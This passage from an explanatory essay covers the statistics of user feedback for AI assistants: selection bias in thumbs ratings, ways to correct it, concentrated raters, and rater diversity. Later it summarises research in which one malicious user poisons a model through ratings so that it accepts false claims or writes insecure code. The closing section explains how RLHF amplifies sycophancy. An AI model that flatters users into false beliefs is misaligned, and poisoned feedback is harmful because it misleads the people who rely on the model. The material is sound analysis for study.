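| English-writing tool (*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*) | Rating of a comment | About 3% of comments viewed |
| ChatGPT | Written feedback within the conversation | About 4% of conversations |
| Trial of a tool for analyzing genetic data | Feedback requested after each analysis | 86.5%, probably an underestimate |

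The ChatGPT figure comes from the WildFeedback dataset, which *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate how rarely people comment. Of 1.02 million conversations, 38,992 contained feedback, and much of it was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

The last row is from *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026). A small group of trial participants who had agreed to give feedback sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations, with individual rates from 67% to 100%. One analysis could span several conversations, so the true rate was probably higher. People will evidently give feedback regularly if they are asked and have agreed in advance, but trial volunteers are a self-selected group.

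At Google, users revealed an opinion through messages 13 times as often as through clicks, even though typing a message takes more effort than clicking a button. They were already typing to get a better answer. Sharma and colleagues draw on social psychology research that treats feedback as a trade-off, in which people give details only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. A correction can improve the next answer, but clicking a thumbs button usually brings the user no visible benefit.

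That benefit also makes messages lean towards complaints. In the Google data, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. If a developer counted only those turns, users would appear satisfied in one of every eight. In the conversations behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 1.25% of users' messages were positive feedback, since satisfied users often leave without replying. Thumbs ratings can lean the other way. About three quarters of those for Claude in late 2024 were positive, as noted earlier. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction worked out for one channel will suit another.

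Dissatisfied users may also stop using the product, and so stop giving ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* compared users' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the following four. The messages of those who didn't come back had been somewhat more negative, though the correlation was weak (0.15). The study excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so it would have missed many people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up. If unhappy users leave, average ratings can rise even if the assistant hasn't improved. Among the users who stay, a few very active ones may supply a large share of the ratings.

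### What 96 clicks are worth

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click the thumbs button 0.8% of the time, and dissatisfied users click it 1.6% of the time.

| | Answers | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 0.8% | 64 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 1.6% | 32 thumbs-down |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.96% | 96 |

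Of the 96 clicks, 64 are positive, so 67% of the answers appear satisfactory. That is 13 percentage points too low, even though everyone who clicked rated honestly.

A formula from Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), separates such an error into three parts. Let G be 1 for an answer that satisfies the user and 0 for one that doesn't, and let R be 1 if the answer gets a click and 0 if it doesn't. Then

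$$\text{average of } G \text{ among clicks} - \text{average of } G \text{ overall} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where f is the share of answers that get a click, σ is the standard deviation of G across all answers, and ρ is the correlation between R and G. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click.

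The formula holds however people decide to click, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation. But it assumes that each recorded rating is correct. A user who gives a thumbs-up to the wrong salary figure because she hasn't checked it adds a different error.

In the example, f is 0.0096, so the middle term is 10.16. Satisfaction is 80%, so σ is 0.4. The correlation is −0.033, which most people would call negligible, but the product of the three terms is −0.133, the full 13-point error.

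Meng uses the same terms to calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly sampled ratings that would have the same typical error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Here that comes to 9, so the developer would do about as well by choosing nine answers at random and getting a truthful rating of each. With only 96 clicks, chance adds a little more error, which lowers the figure to about 8.

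Collecting more clicks doesn't help. If the assistant gives 10 million answers and the click rates stay the same, the developer gets 96,000 clicks, 67% of them positive, but this estimate is still only as accurate as one from nine random ratings. The usual 95% margin of error, which allows only for chance, shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 0.3, so the extra data makes the developer more confident in a misleading estimate, as Meng warns.

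Raising everyone's response rate in proportion doesn't help either. If half the satisfied users and all the dissatisfied ones clicked, 60% of answers would have a rating, far more than for any thumbs button in the table. But 4,000 ratings would be positive and 2,000 negative, so the positive share would still be 67%. Only narrowing the gap between the two groups' click rates reduces the error.

Meng applied the formula to polling on the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, a survey with 2.3 million respondents, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng's slides *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy* also list a 2021 *Nature* paper that found that large unrepresentative surveys had overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the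 United States.

In both cases, researchers could eventually compare the surveys with official counts, but no such count exists for users' satisfaction with an assistant. Meng points out that ρ can't be estimated from the ratings alone, because the data has no non-responders to compare with the people who responded.

### Why clicks alone can't reveal satisfaction

Suppose instead that 67% of the answers satisfy users, and that everyone clicks 0.96% of the time whether satisfied or not. The developer would again receive 64 thumbs-up and 32 thumbs-down. Many other combinations give the same result:

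| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.28% | 0.64% |
| 67% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 1.60% |
| 95% | 0.67% | 6.40% |

The developer has two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, and wants to work out three: true satisfaction and the two click rates. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, stress that no statistical method can get around this limitation of the data without outside information.

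Without any assumptions about the 9,904 users who didn't click, we can conclude only that true satisfaction is between 0.6%, if they were all dissatisfied, and 99.7%, if they were all satisfied.

The damage to training depends on whether dissatisfaction affects click rates differently for different kinds of answer. If dissatisfied users are always twice as likely to click as satisfied users, every kind of answer looks worse than it is, but the ranking stays the same. Suppose instead that programmers are four times as likely to click when dissatisfied, while people who ask for poems click equally often either way. Programming answers that satisfy 80% of users will get 50% positive clicks, and poems that satisfy 70% will get 70%. A reward model trained on those clicks would score the poems higher.

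### Asking a random sample

The most direct remedy is for the developer to choose whose ratings to collect, for example by picking 400 of the 10,000 answers at random and asking the users who received them whether they were satisfied. If all of them replied truthfully, the satisfaction rate in the survey would usually be within 4 percentage points of the rate for all 10,000 answers. By Meng's measure, those 400 ratings are worth more than 40 times as much as the clicks, so a developer combining the two should give the survey about 98% of the weight.

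Sampling answers gives frequent users more influence than occasional ones. A developer that wants each person to count equally should sample users first and then pick one answer from each.

Some users won't reply, so the ratings are again self-selected. Suppose 240 of the 400 (60%) respond, and 80% of those, or 192, are satisfied. The opinions of the other 160 are unknown. If none of them was satisfied, the true share in the sample is 192 out of 400, or 48%. If all of them were, it is 352 out of 400, or 88%.

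$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\% \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 = 88\%$$

The width of this range equals the share who didn't respond, here 40 points. Asking more people at the same response rate would reduce the error due to chance but wouldn't narrow the range. The extremes are unlikely, since silent users are rarely all happy or all unhappy, but the replies alone can't show where in the range the true figure is.

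Following up with the people who didn't respond narrows the range. Suppose reminders persuade 100 of the 160 to answer, and 60 of them are satisfied. The developer now has replies from 85% of the sample, including 252 satisfied users. The satisfaction rate for the whole sample must then be between 63% and 78%, which rules out the 80% figure from the first round.

It may be cheaper to pursue a few people harder. The developer could choose 40 of the 160 at random and offer them enough money that they all reply. If 24 of the 40 are satisfied, that suggests 60% for the silent group as a whole. Weighting the two groups by size gives

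$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 72\%,$$

with a margin of error of about 7 points. This works only if nearly all of the 40 respond. If just the friendliest 15 do, the developer has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Better design can also make feedback easier to give. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of verifying an answer. They built FeedbackGPT, an interface meant to lower those barriers, and tested it on 20 people. The participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. But they had all agreed to take part, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an interface would attract a more representative group of users.

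A developer could go further and block the conversation until the user clicks a rating, which would reduce self-selection but lead some users to click carelessly. Suppose all 10,000 users have to answer, and a fifth click at random to dismiss the question. If true satisfaction is 80%, the result is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. That is closer to the truth than the 67% from voluntary clicks, but the advantage would disappear if about 44% of users clicked at random. Random clicks would also make individual ratings less reliable for training. Since each interruption annoys people, asking a small random share of users makes more sense than asking everyone.

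### Weighting the ratings a developer already has

A developer who knows how likely each group was to click can weight each click by one divided by that probability. In the example, a satisfied user clicks 0.8% of the time, so each thumbs-up represents 125 satisfied users, while each thumbs-down represents 62.5 dissatisfied users.

$$64 \times 125 = 8{,}000 \qquad\qquad 32 \times 62.5 = 2{,}000$$

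This recovers the true figure of 80%. With so few clicks, chance would still leave a margin of error of about 7 points even if the rates were known exactly.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the developer wrongly believes dissatisfied users are 1.5 times as likely to click, it will calculate 75%. If it believes they are three times as likely, it will calculate 86%.

A developer can estimate the ratio with a random survey. If 400 users are surveyed, all reply, and 80% are satisfied, the developer can compare that result with the clicks from the same period and calculate that dissatisfied users click about twice as often as satisfied ones. Given sampling error in the survey alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.6. The developer can then use the ratio to correct later clicks without running a survey every week, as long as people's clicking habits stay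 the same. A redesigned button or a new group of users could change those habits.

Weighting by group needs less information, because developers usually know what their users ask about. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are about programming and 8,000 are about writing.

| Topic | Answers | True satisfaction | Click rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2,000 | 50% | 3% | 30 | 30 |
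| Writing | 8,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 36 | 4 |

Overall, 66% of the clicks are positive, which is too low because programmers account for 60% of the clicks but only 20% of the answers. The developer can get the correct figure by calculating the share of positive clicks for each topic and weighting it by the topic's share of answers, which gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

The method works here because satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to click. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to click in both topics, the share of positive ratings would be 33% for programming and 82% for writing, and the weighted result would be 72%. Weighting by group corrects for differences in click rates between topics, but not for dissatisfied users clicking more often within each topic.

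### A Bayesian correction and its limits

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco try to correct for both problems without surveying anyone. Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range. It automatically sorts conversations into topics and estimates the share of satisfied users and the two click rates for each topic. It then weights each topic by its share of all conversations.

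The clicks alone can't determine three unknowns, so the method relies on assumptions about how people click. In the main version, satisfied users click about 7% of the time, with 4% to 11% as the most plausible range. Dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan make no strong assumption about satisfaction, because that would build the answer into the method.

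They tested it on simulated clicks. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They treated any answer with a score of 7 or more as satisfying the user, which made 62% of answers satisfactory. The sorting program couldn't place about half of the 20,000 answers in a topic, so the researchers dropped those and kept 10,232 answers in 18 topics. They then simulated users whose click rates depended on the topic and on whether they were satisfied.

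The table gives the error of three methods, in percentage points, as the simulated users became more likely to click when dissatisfied. The ratio varied by topic, and the first column gives its maximum.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Simple average of clicks | Weighted by topic | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
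| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The Bayesian method was by far the best of the three when dissatisfied users clicked more often than satisfied ones. It was the worst when both groups clicked equally often, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell from the clicks whether the correction is helping.

Versions with other assumptions gave inaccurate estimates at a maximum ratio of 10. One that assumed equal click rates within each topic estimated satisfaction at 36%, with a narrow range of 33% to 40%. Another allowed the two rates to differ but assumed that they were the same for every topic, and its estimate of 85% was too high. A third made only weak assumptions about the rates and estimated 30%, but even its wide range of 14% to 53% did not include the true value.

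The main version's assumptions suited the simulation unusually well. Morandi and Viswanathan set the simulated click rates for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, with an average of 7%, the same rate the method starts from. They advise developers not to use these defaults blindly. For a product like Google's programming assistant, where users clicked on 0.6% of turns, 7% would be far too high.

They suggest that developers instead set the starting values from their own totals, using a shortcut that assumes about half of users are satisfied. In the thumbs example, the shortcut gives click rates of 1.28% for satisfied users and 0.64% for dissatisfied ones, the rates at which 64 thumbs-up and 32 thumbs-down would imply 50% satisfaction. The method allows the rates to vary around these values, but it would start with a satisfaction estimate 30 points too low and the assumption that satisfied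 users click more, when in fact they click less.

Morandi and Viswanathan defend the shortcut by arguing that true satisfaction with a commercial product will be between 30% and 70%, so the resulting errors are small. But in their main example of the problem, a live system, satisfaction was 34% according to the feedback and 83% after correction, which is outside that range. The example comes from an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% appears to be an estimate, not a direct measurement. If the estimate is right, the feedback clicks were less informative than the opinion of one user chosen at random.

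In 50 repeated simulations with a maximum ratio of 10, the method's 95% range included the true value every time, although its central estimate was too low in 45 of them. But the range was typically 40 points wide, about what a developer would get from a random sample of 23 users. The simulated users also rated 17% of answers, a far higher share than real users rate.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged for quality. If a developer picks those conversations at random and the judgments are sound, a few hundred would give a more precise estimate of overall satisfaction than the correction did in these tests. The clicks would then be most useful for tracking changes between surveys and for finding topics where the assistant does badly.

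## When a few raters supply most of the ratings

A developer who has corrected for which users give ratings still has to consider how many ratings each user gives. If one user gives 1,000 ratings and another gives one, a reward model trained on all of them learns almost entirely from the first user. *Cura* (2023) used voting records that Reddit account owners had made public, and the most active 10% of these accounts had cast 86% of the votes. People who rate that much may have unusual tastes. Even if they don't, a few of them can't represent the range of opinion among thousands of users.

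### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters is the number of equally active people who would represent opinion as well as an unequal pool does. If m is the number of ratings each person gave, it is

$$n_{\text{raters}} = \frac{\left(\sum m\right)^2}{\sum m^2}.$$

If everyone gives the same number of ratings, the result equals the number of people. It falls as the ratings are split less evenly among them.

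Suppose 20 raters give 400 ratings each and 200 give 10 each, for a total of 10,000. The sum of the squares is 20 × 160,000 + 200 × 100 = 3,220,000. Dividing 10,000² by that sum gives about 31, so the 220 people count as about 31 equally active raters. The 20 most active would count as 20 on their own, so the other 200 add only about 11. By the same formula, 1,000 accounts with Reddit's pattern of activity would count as 135 at most.

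The effective number measures only how evenly raters share the work. It is the same for 31 accountants as for 31 people drawn at random from an assistant's users, if everyone is equally active, although the accountants are less representative of those users.

### When a cap is worth the lost ratings

A developer can raise the effective number of raters by capping how many ratings it uses from each person. With a cap of 50, the 20 active raters contribute 1,000 ratings instead of 8,000. The developer discards 7,000 of its 10,000 ratings, and the effective number rises to 3,000² / 70,000, or about 129.

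Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the raters differ. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two sound answers. Let τ be the standard deviation of that preference across raters, σ the typical variation in one rater's choices, and N the number of ratings used. If activity is unrelated to taste, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n_{\text{raters}}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

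A cap shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Under the table's assumptions, raters choose the longer answer half the time on average, and in the third row their individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| | No cap | Cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Effective number of raters | 31 | 129 |
| Typical error if tastes differ | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
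| Typical error if everyone has the same taste | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

The two options are equally good when the standard deviation across raters is about 5 points, so the cap should be better on most questions of taste.

A cap helps more if active raters have different tastes from occasional raters. If active raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time and occasional raters choose it 50% of the time, the average is 66% without the cap and 57% with it. Weighting all 220 people equally would make it 52%.

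A reward model also needs examples of many kinds of answer, so discarding 7,000 ratings can do more harm than the formula implies. The developer could instead keep them all and count each of an active rater's 400 ratings as one eighth of a rating, which gives the same effective number and keeps every prompt.

### The people behind the early assistants

Early projects relied on very few people. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Its data came from 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half, so the effective number of contractors was at most 18.

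Anthropic's data for an early assistant was similarly concentrated. Roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of it, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). No matter how many people supplied the rest, the effective number of raters can't have been much above 31, the same figure as in the example.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says the company chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers, which would tend to narrow the range of opinion further. It couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and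 most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) adds that 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and that OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4 or later work.

Labelers on OpenAI's summarization project two years earlier were more likely to be White and American, according to a survey of 21 of them by Stiennon and colleagues. Both surveys were voluntary, so self-selection may also have affected their results.

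A model's outlook is hard to trace to its raters. OpenAI's researchers looked at 64 answers from a version of WebGPT to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers thought the contractors' views, the model's original training text, the search results and the researchers' own views might all have contributed.

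### The case for practiced raters

Relying on a few people has advantages. A developer can train 20 raters closely and answer their questions, which would be expensive with 220. Anthropic invited its chosen workers to a chat channel, where they reported problems. When they pointed out that some models were slow to respond, the company raised their pay.

If practice makes raters more accurate, a cap also lowers the average accuracy of the ratings. Suppose the 20 active raters judge factual comparisons correctly 85% of the time and the occasional raters 70%. A cap of 50 then reduces the share of correct ratings from 82% to 75%, and it also reduces the total number of ratings.

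The evidence that practice has this effect is thin. Anthropic's researchers thought the quality of their workers had probably improved during the project, but the group also changed over that time. Workers agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time on average. They often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking.

The InstructGPT project compared contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening with a separate group the company hadn't screened. The screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and the unscreened ones 77%, which gives no sign that the carefully chosen group was more consistent. The comparison doesn't test the effect of practice, and agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

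Another reason to collect many ratings from one person is to learn what that person wants. An assistant that adapts to individuals needs enough examples from each person to distinguish a lasting preference from a passing one.

A developer could use both kinds of rater for the salary question. Practiced raters could check that £29,700 is correct, with no limit on how many ratings each person gives. A larger pool, with a limit per person, could decide how much of the calculation to show.

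### Datasets built for wider representation

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded who gave each rating and limited how much any one person contributed by asking each participant for six conversations with AI models. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, so the effective number of raters is at least about 1,300, provided few people went over six.

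The researchers recruited samples of 300 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many crowd workers wouldn't dominate. The combined sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

To test how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people and ranked 21 models by each group's ratings. The order of the top ten varied widely between groups. Rankings also differed by region, with one model seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall and another seven places lower among those in Asia.

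The researchers then let small groups pick a model for everyone and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less on average, so a dataset with an effective number of about 31 may have the same problem. Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 White Americans chose slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but worse for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was the favorite among the four on offer only 45% of the time in the US sample.

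Researchers still use PRISM because it is one of the few datasets that link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses it to study how to adapt models to individuals.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, trained them and checked their attention. The table draws on their comparison with earlier datasets.

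| | Anthropic's assistant data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Mean per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Median per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

In both newer datasets the median is close to the mean, which suggests that no small group supplied most of the ratings. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ. In the other two datasets, each prompt has a single rater.

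A wide pool of raters helps little if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, raters can't show which kind they prefer. In a survey of 15,000 people across five countries, preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The range of English answers from 21 leading models included only 41% of people's positions.

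To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, instead of generating four answers independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices among these more varied answers could learn any of the four sets of values, while those trained on independently generated answers barely changed. An AI judge replaced the human raters and also scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers can make this learning possible, but not how well it would work with human ratings.

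### Public voting sites

The people who vote on public comparison sites are an unusual group, even though anyone can vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzes one such site's votes on pairs of models that didn't change over time. About 717,000 votes were on English prompts, 133,000 on Chinese and 114,000 on Russian. Spanish, which has far more speakers than Russian, had 22,000. In every major language, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by at least 1.5 percentage points a month. According to the title, the cause is rising standards. Whatever the cause, votes from different months don't measure the same thing, even when the models haven't changed.

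The French government runs a voting site, compar:IA, to collect ratings in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors between October 2024 and February 2026. Visitors don't need an account, which makes voting easier and protects their privacy. The site records only short-term session identifiers and doesn't collect visitors' age, occupation or education.

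The operators of compar:IA don't know who cast its votes, so nobody can calculate an effective number of raters. One person who returns 50 times looks much the same in the data as 50 people who each visit once. The operators could cap votes per session but not per person, and they can't weight votes to match the French population.

Termignon and colleagues do know that the site appeals to people already interested in AI and that schools and universities use it heavily. A national digital-skills program was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Professional questions are probably scarce, because the operators may publish any prompt and people hesitate to submit confidential work. The researchers are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds. These would help, though people who answer might differ from those who don't.

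Voting sites usually rank models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, and a very small number of votes can decide the order at the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two put a different model first.

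In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. A vote moves the scores more when the formula had given its result a low probability, so upsets like these have the most influence.

The test looks for the worst case, so losing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result also reflects how close the models were as much as it reflects the voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games would change the top team, even though there is no doubt who won those games. Rankings from MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, were much more robust. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also covered only six models, which may have left wider gaps between them.

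### Coordinated and persistent users

The same sensitivity makes voting sites a target for manipulation. Huang and colleagues summarize research in which a few hundred dishonest votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's rankings. Careless votes can also distort rankings. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

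Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single malicious user with no special access could use prompts and thumbs ratings to make a model more likely to accept false claims or write insecure code, without lowering its scores on a general test. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the total. The researchers suggest this is because malicious ratings all favor the same behavior, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and don't counteract them.

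These experiments used small, openly available models and simulated feedback, and commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. False claims also affected the model much less when it wrote its own answer than when it chose between two options. The study shows that the weakness exists, but not how easily someone could exploit it in a major product.

If a user's influence depends on the absolute number of ratings they supply, a growing user base offers little protection, and a cap should be a fixed number of ratings rather than a percentage. A cap of 0.1% per user allows one person to supply 100 ratings when the total is 100,000, but 10,000 when the total is 10 million.

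A cap applies to each account separately, so someone who opens 100 accounts can give 5,000 ratings under a cap of 50, and the formula counts her as 100 raters. Identity checks make each extra account harder to open, and limits on how fast an account can vote slow down automated voting. Huang and colleagues report that such measures make rankings more robust. But identity checks add effort and reduce privacy for honest users, which is why compar:IA has avoided compulsory accounts.

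Developers can also search for suspicious patterns, but unusual ratings may be sincere. Suppose 10,000 users include 20 malicious users and 500 honest users with minority tastes. A detector flags 90% of the malicious users, 10% of the minority and 1% of everyone else. Only 18 of the 163 people it flags are malicious. Excluding everyone flagged would remove most of the malicious users, but also a tenth of the minority, whose opinions the dataset may already lack. A coordinated group may be harder to catch than a lone user because its members' ratings agree with one another.

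In one project, Meta chose to filter user feedback very little. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), it trained a reward model on the "love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. It kept adversarial examples in the data, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases. Meta also used two other reward models, one trained on experts' comparisons and one designed to detect harmful answers, so the chatbot's training didn't depend entirely on the users who sent reactions.

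## How training magnifies errors in the ratings

Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong one in the assistant's behavior. If 60% of raters prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user, the trained assistant may agree with such users almost every time. Bias can also give the worse answer the higher score, which noise usually doesn't do, and more training then makes the assistant worse.

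### One score for people who disagree

A reward model's input is a prompt and an answer, usually with no information about the person who rated the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't among the model's inputs. Its examples include who the rater is and what she was told to look for. A rater's deadline also fits the definition, as does whether she rated advice before or after seeing how it turned out.

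In a hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 well-off students and gives 20 points to each of 20 poorer students. The net gain is 400 − 80 = 320 points. But 80% of the students prefer the answer that leaves the grant out, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 higher.

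None of these students made a mistake, but their choices don't show how much the grant matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. Response times might supply some of the missing information, but so far they have worked poorly on real ratings of AI answers.

With more than two answers, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, and there are n answers, the Borda count of a is

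$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where a counts as winning half the time against itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Under this rule, the ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of students are well off and 40% are poorer, and the assistant can leave the grant out, mention it briefly or describe it at length. Well-off students like no mention best, then the brief mention, then the long description. Poorer students like the brief mention best, then the long description, then no mention. The table gives each answer's average share of wins against the other two, which produces the same ranking as the Borda count.

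| | No mention | Brief mention | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates honestly | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Well-off students pretend to like the brief mention least | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Although 60% of students prefer no mention, honest ratings give the brief mention the highest score because it beats the long description every time. If the developer had left out the long description, the answer with no mention would have won. The second row shows that the majority can also make that answer win by lying about which answer it likes least. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the system have a reason to do this.

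The Borda count also gives less weight to very large benefits and harms than an average would. That hurts the poorer students here, but it could protect other users from a few people with extreme demands.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, with a wide range for answers that raters disagree about. The researchers tested it on the data for Anthropic's early assistant, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model had no labels showing which standard the raters had used. In one version of the method, the prompt and answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness ratings and 77% with only the harmlessness ratings. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers combined the two sets, so the method had detected the conflict between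 the two standards.

They then tried prompts that people had written to trick assistants into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. Another version of the new method did so for 32% when the researchers ranked replies by average score, but for only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each reply's range. This version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A developer can therefore use the range to avoid answers that some raters strongly object to, but the range doesn't show which raters are right.

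### How optimization enlarges a small gap

Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training increases it.

Suppose the user with the salary question adds that she thinks she is back to £30,000. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

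$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β is the strength of optimization. It is larger when the developer puts a weaker penalty on moving away from the original assistant.

If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, the reward model scores agreement about 0.4 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the raters instead share no bias, and 73% of them would choose the correction when making no mistakes, random mistakes in 28% of ratings reduce this to 60%. The reward model then scores the correction about 0.4 higher, and each unit of β divides the odds of agreement by 1.5.

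| Strength of optimization (β) | Agreement with the user, biased ratings | Agreement with the user, noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Both sets of ratings are equally far from an even split. Strong optimization almost eliminates the effect of the noise, but when the ratings favor agreement 60% of the time, it produces a model that agrees 96% of the time.

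Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g measure any behavior, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. Training changes its average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original assistant's answers. A behavior becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high scores, even if nobody intended to reward it. In the biased case with β = 5, the multiplier is 7.59 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59 = 1.38 and the average multiplier is 2.98, so agreement rises by 46 percentage points.

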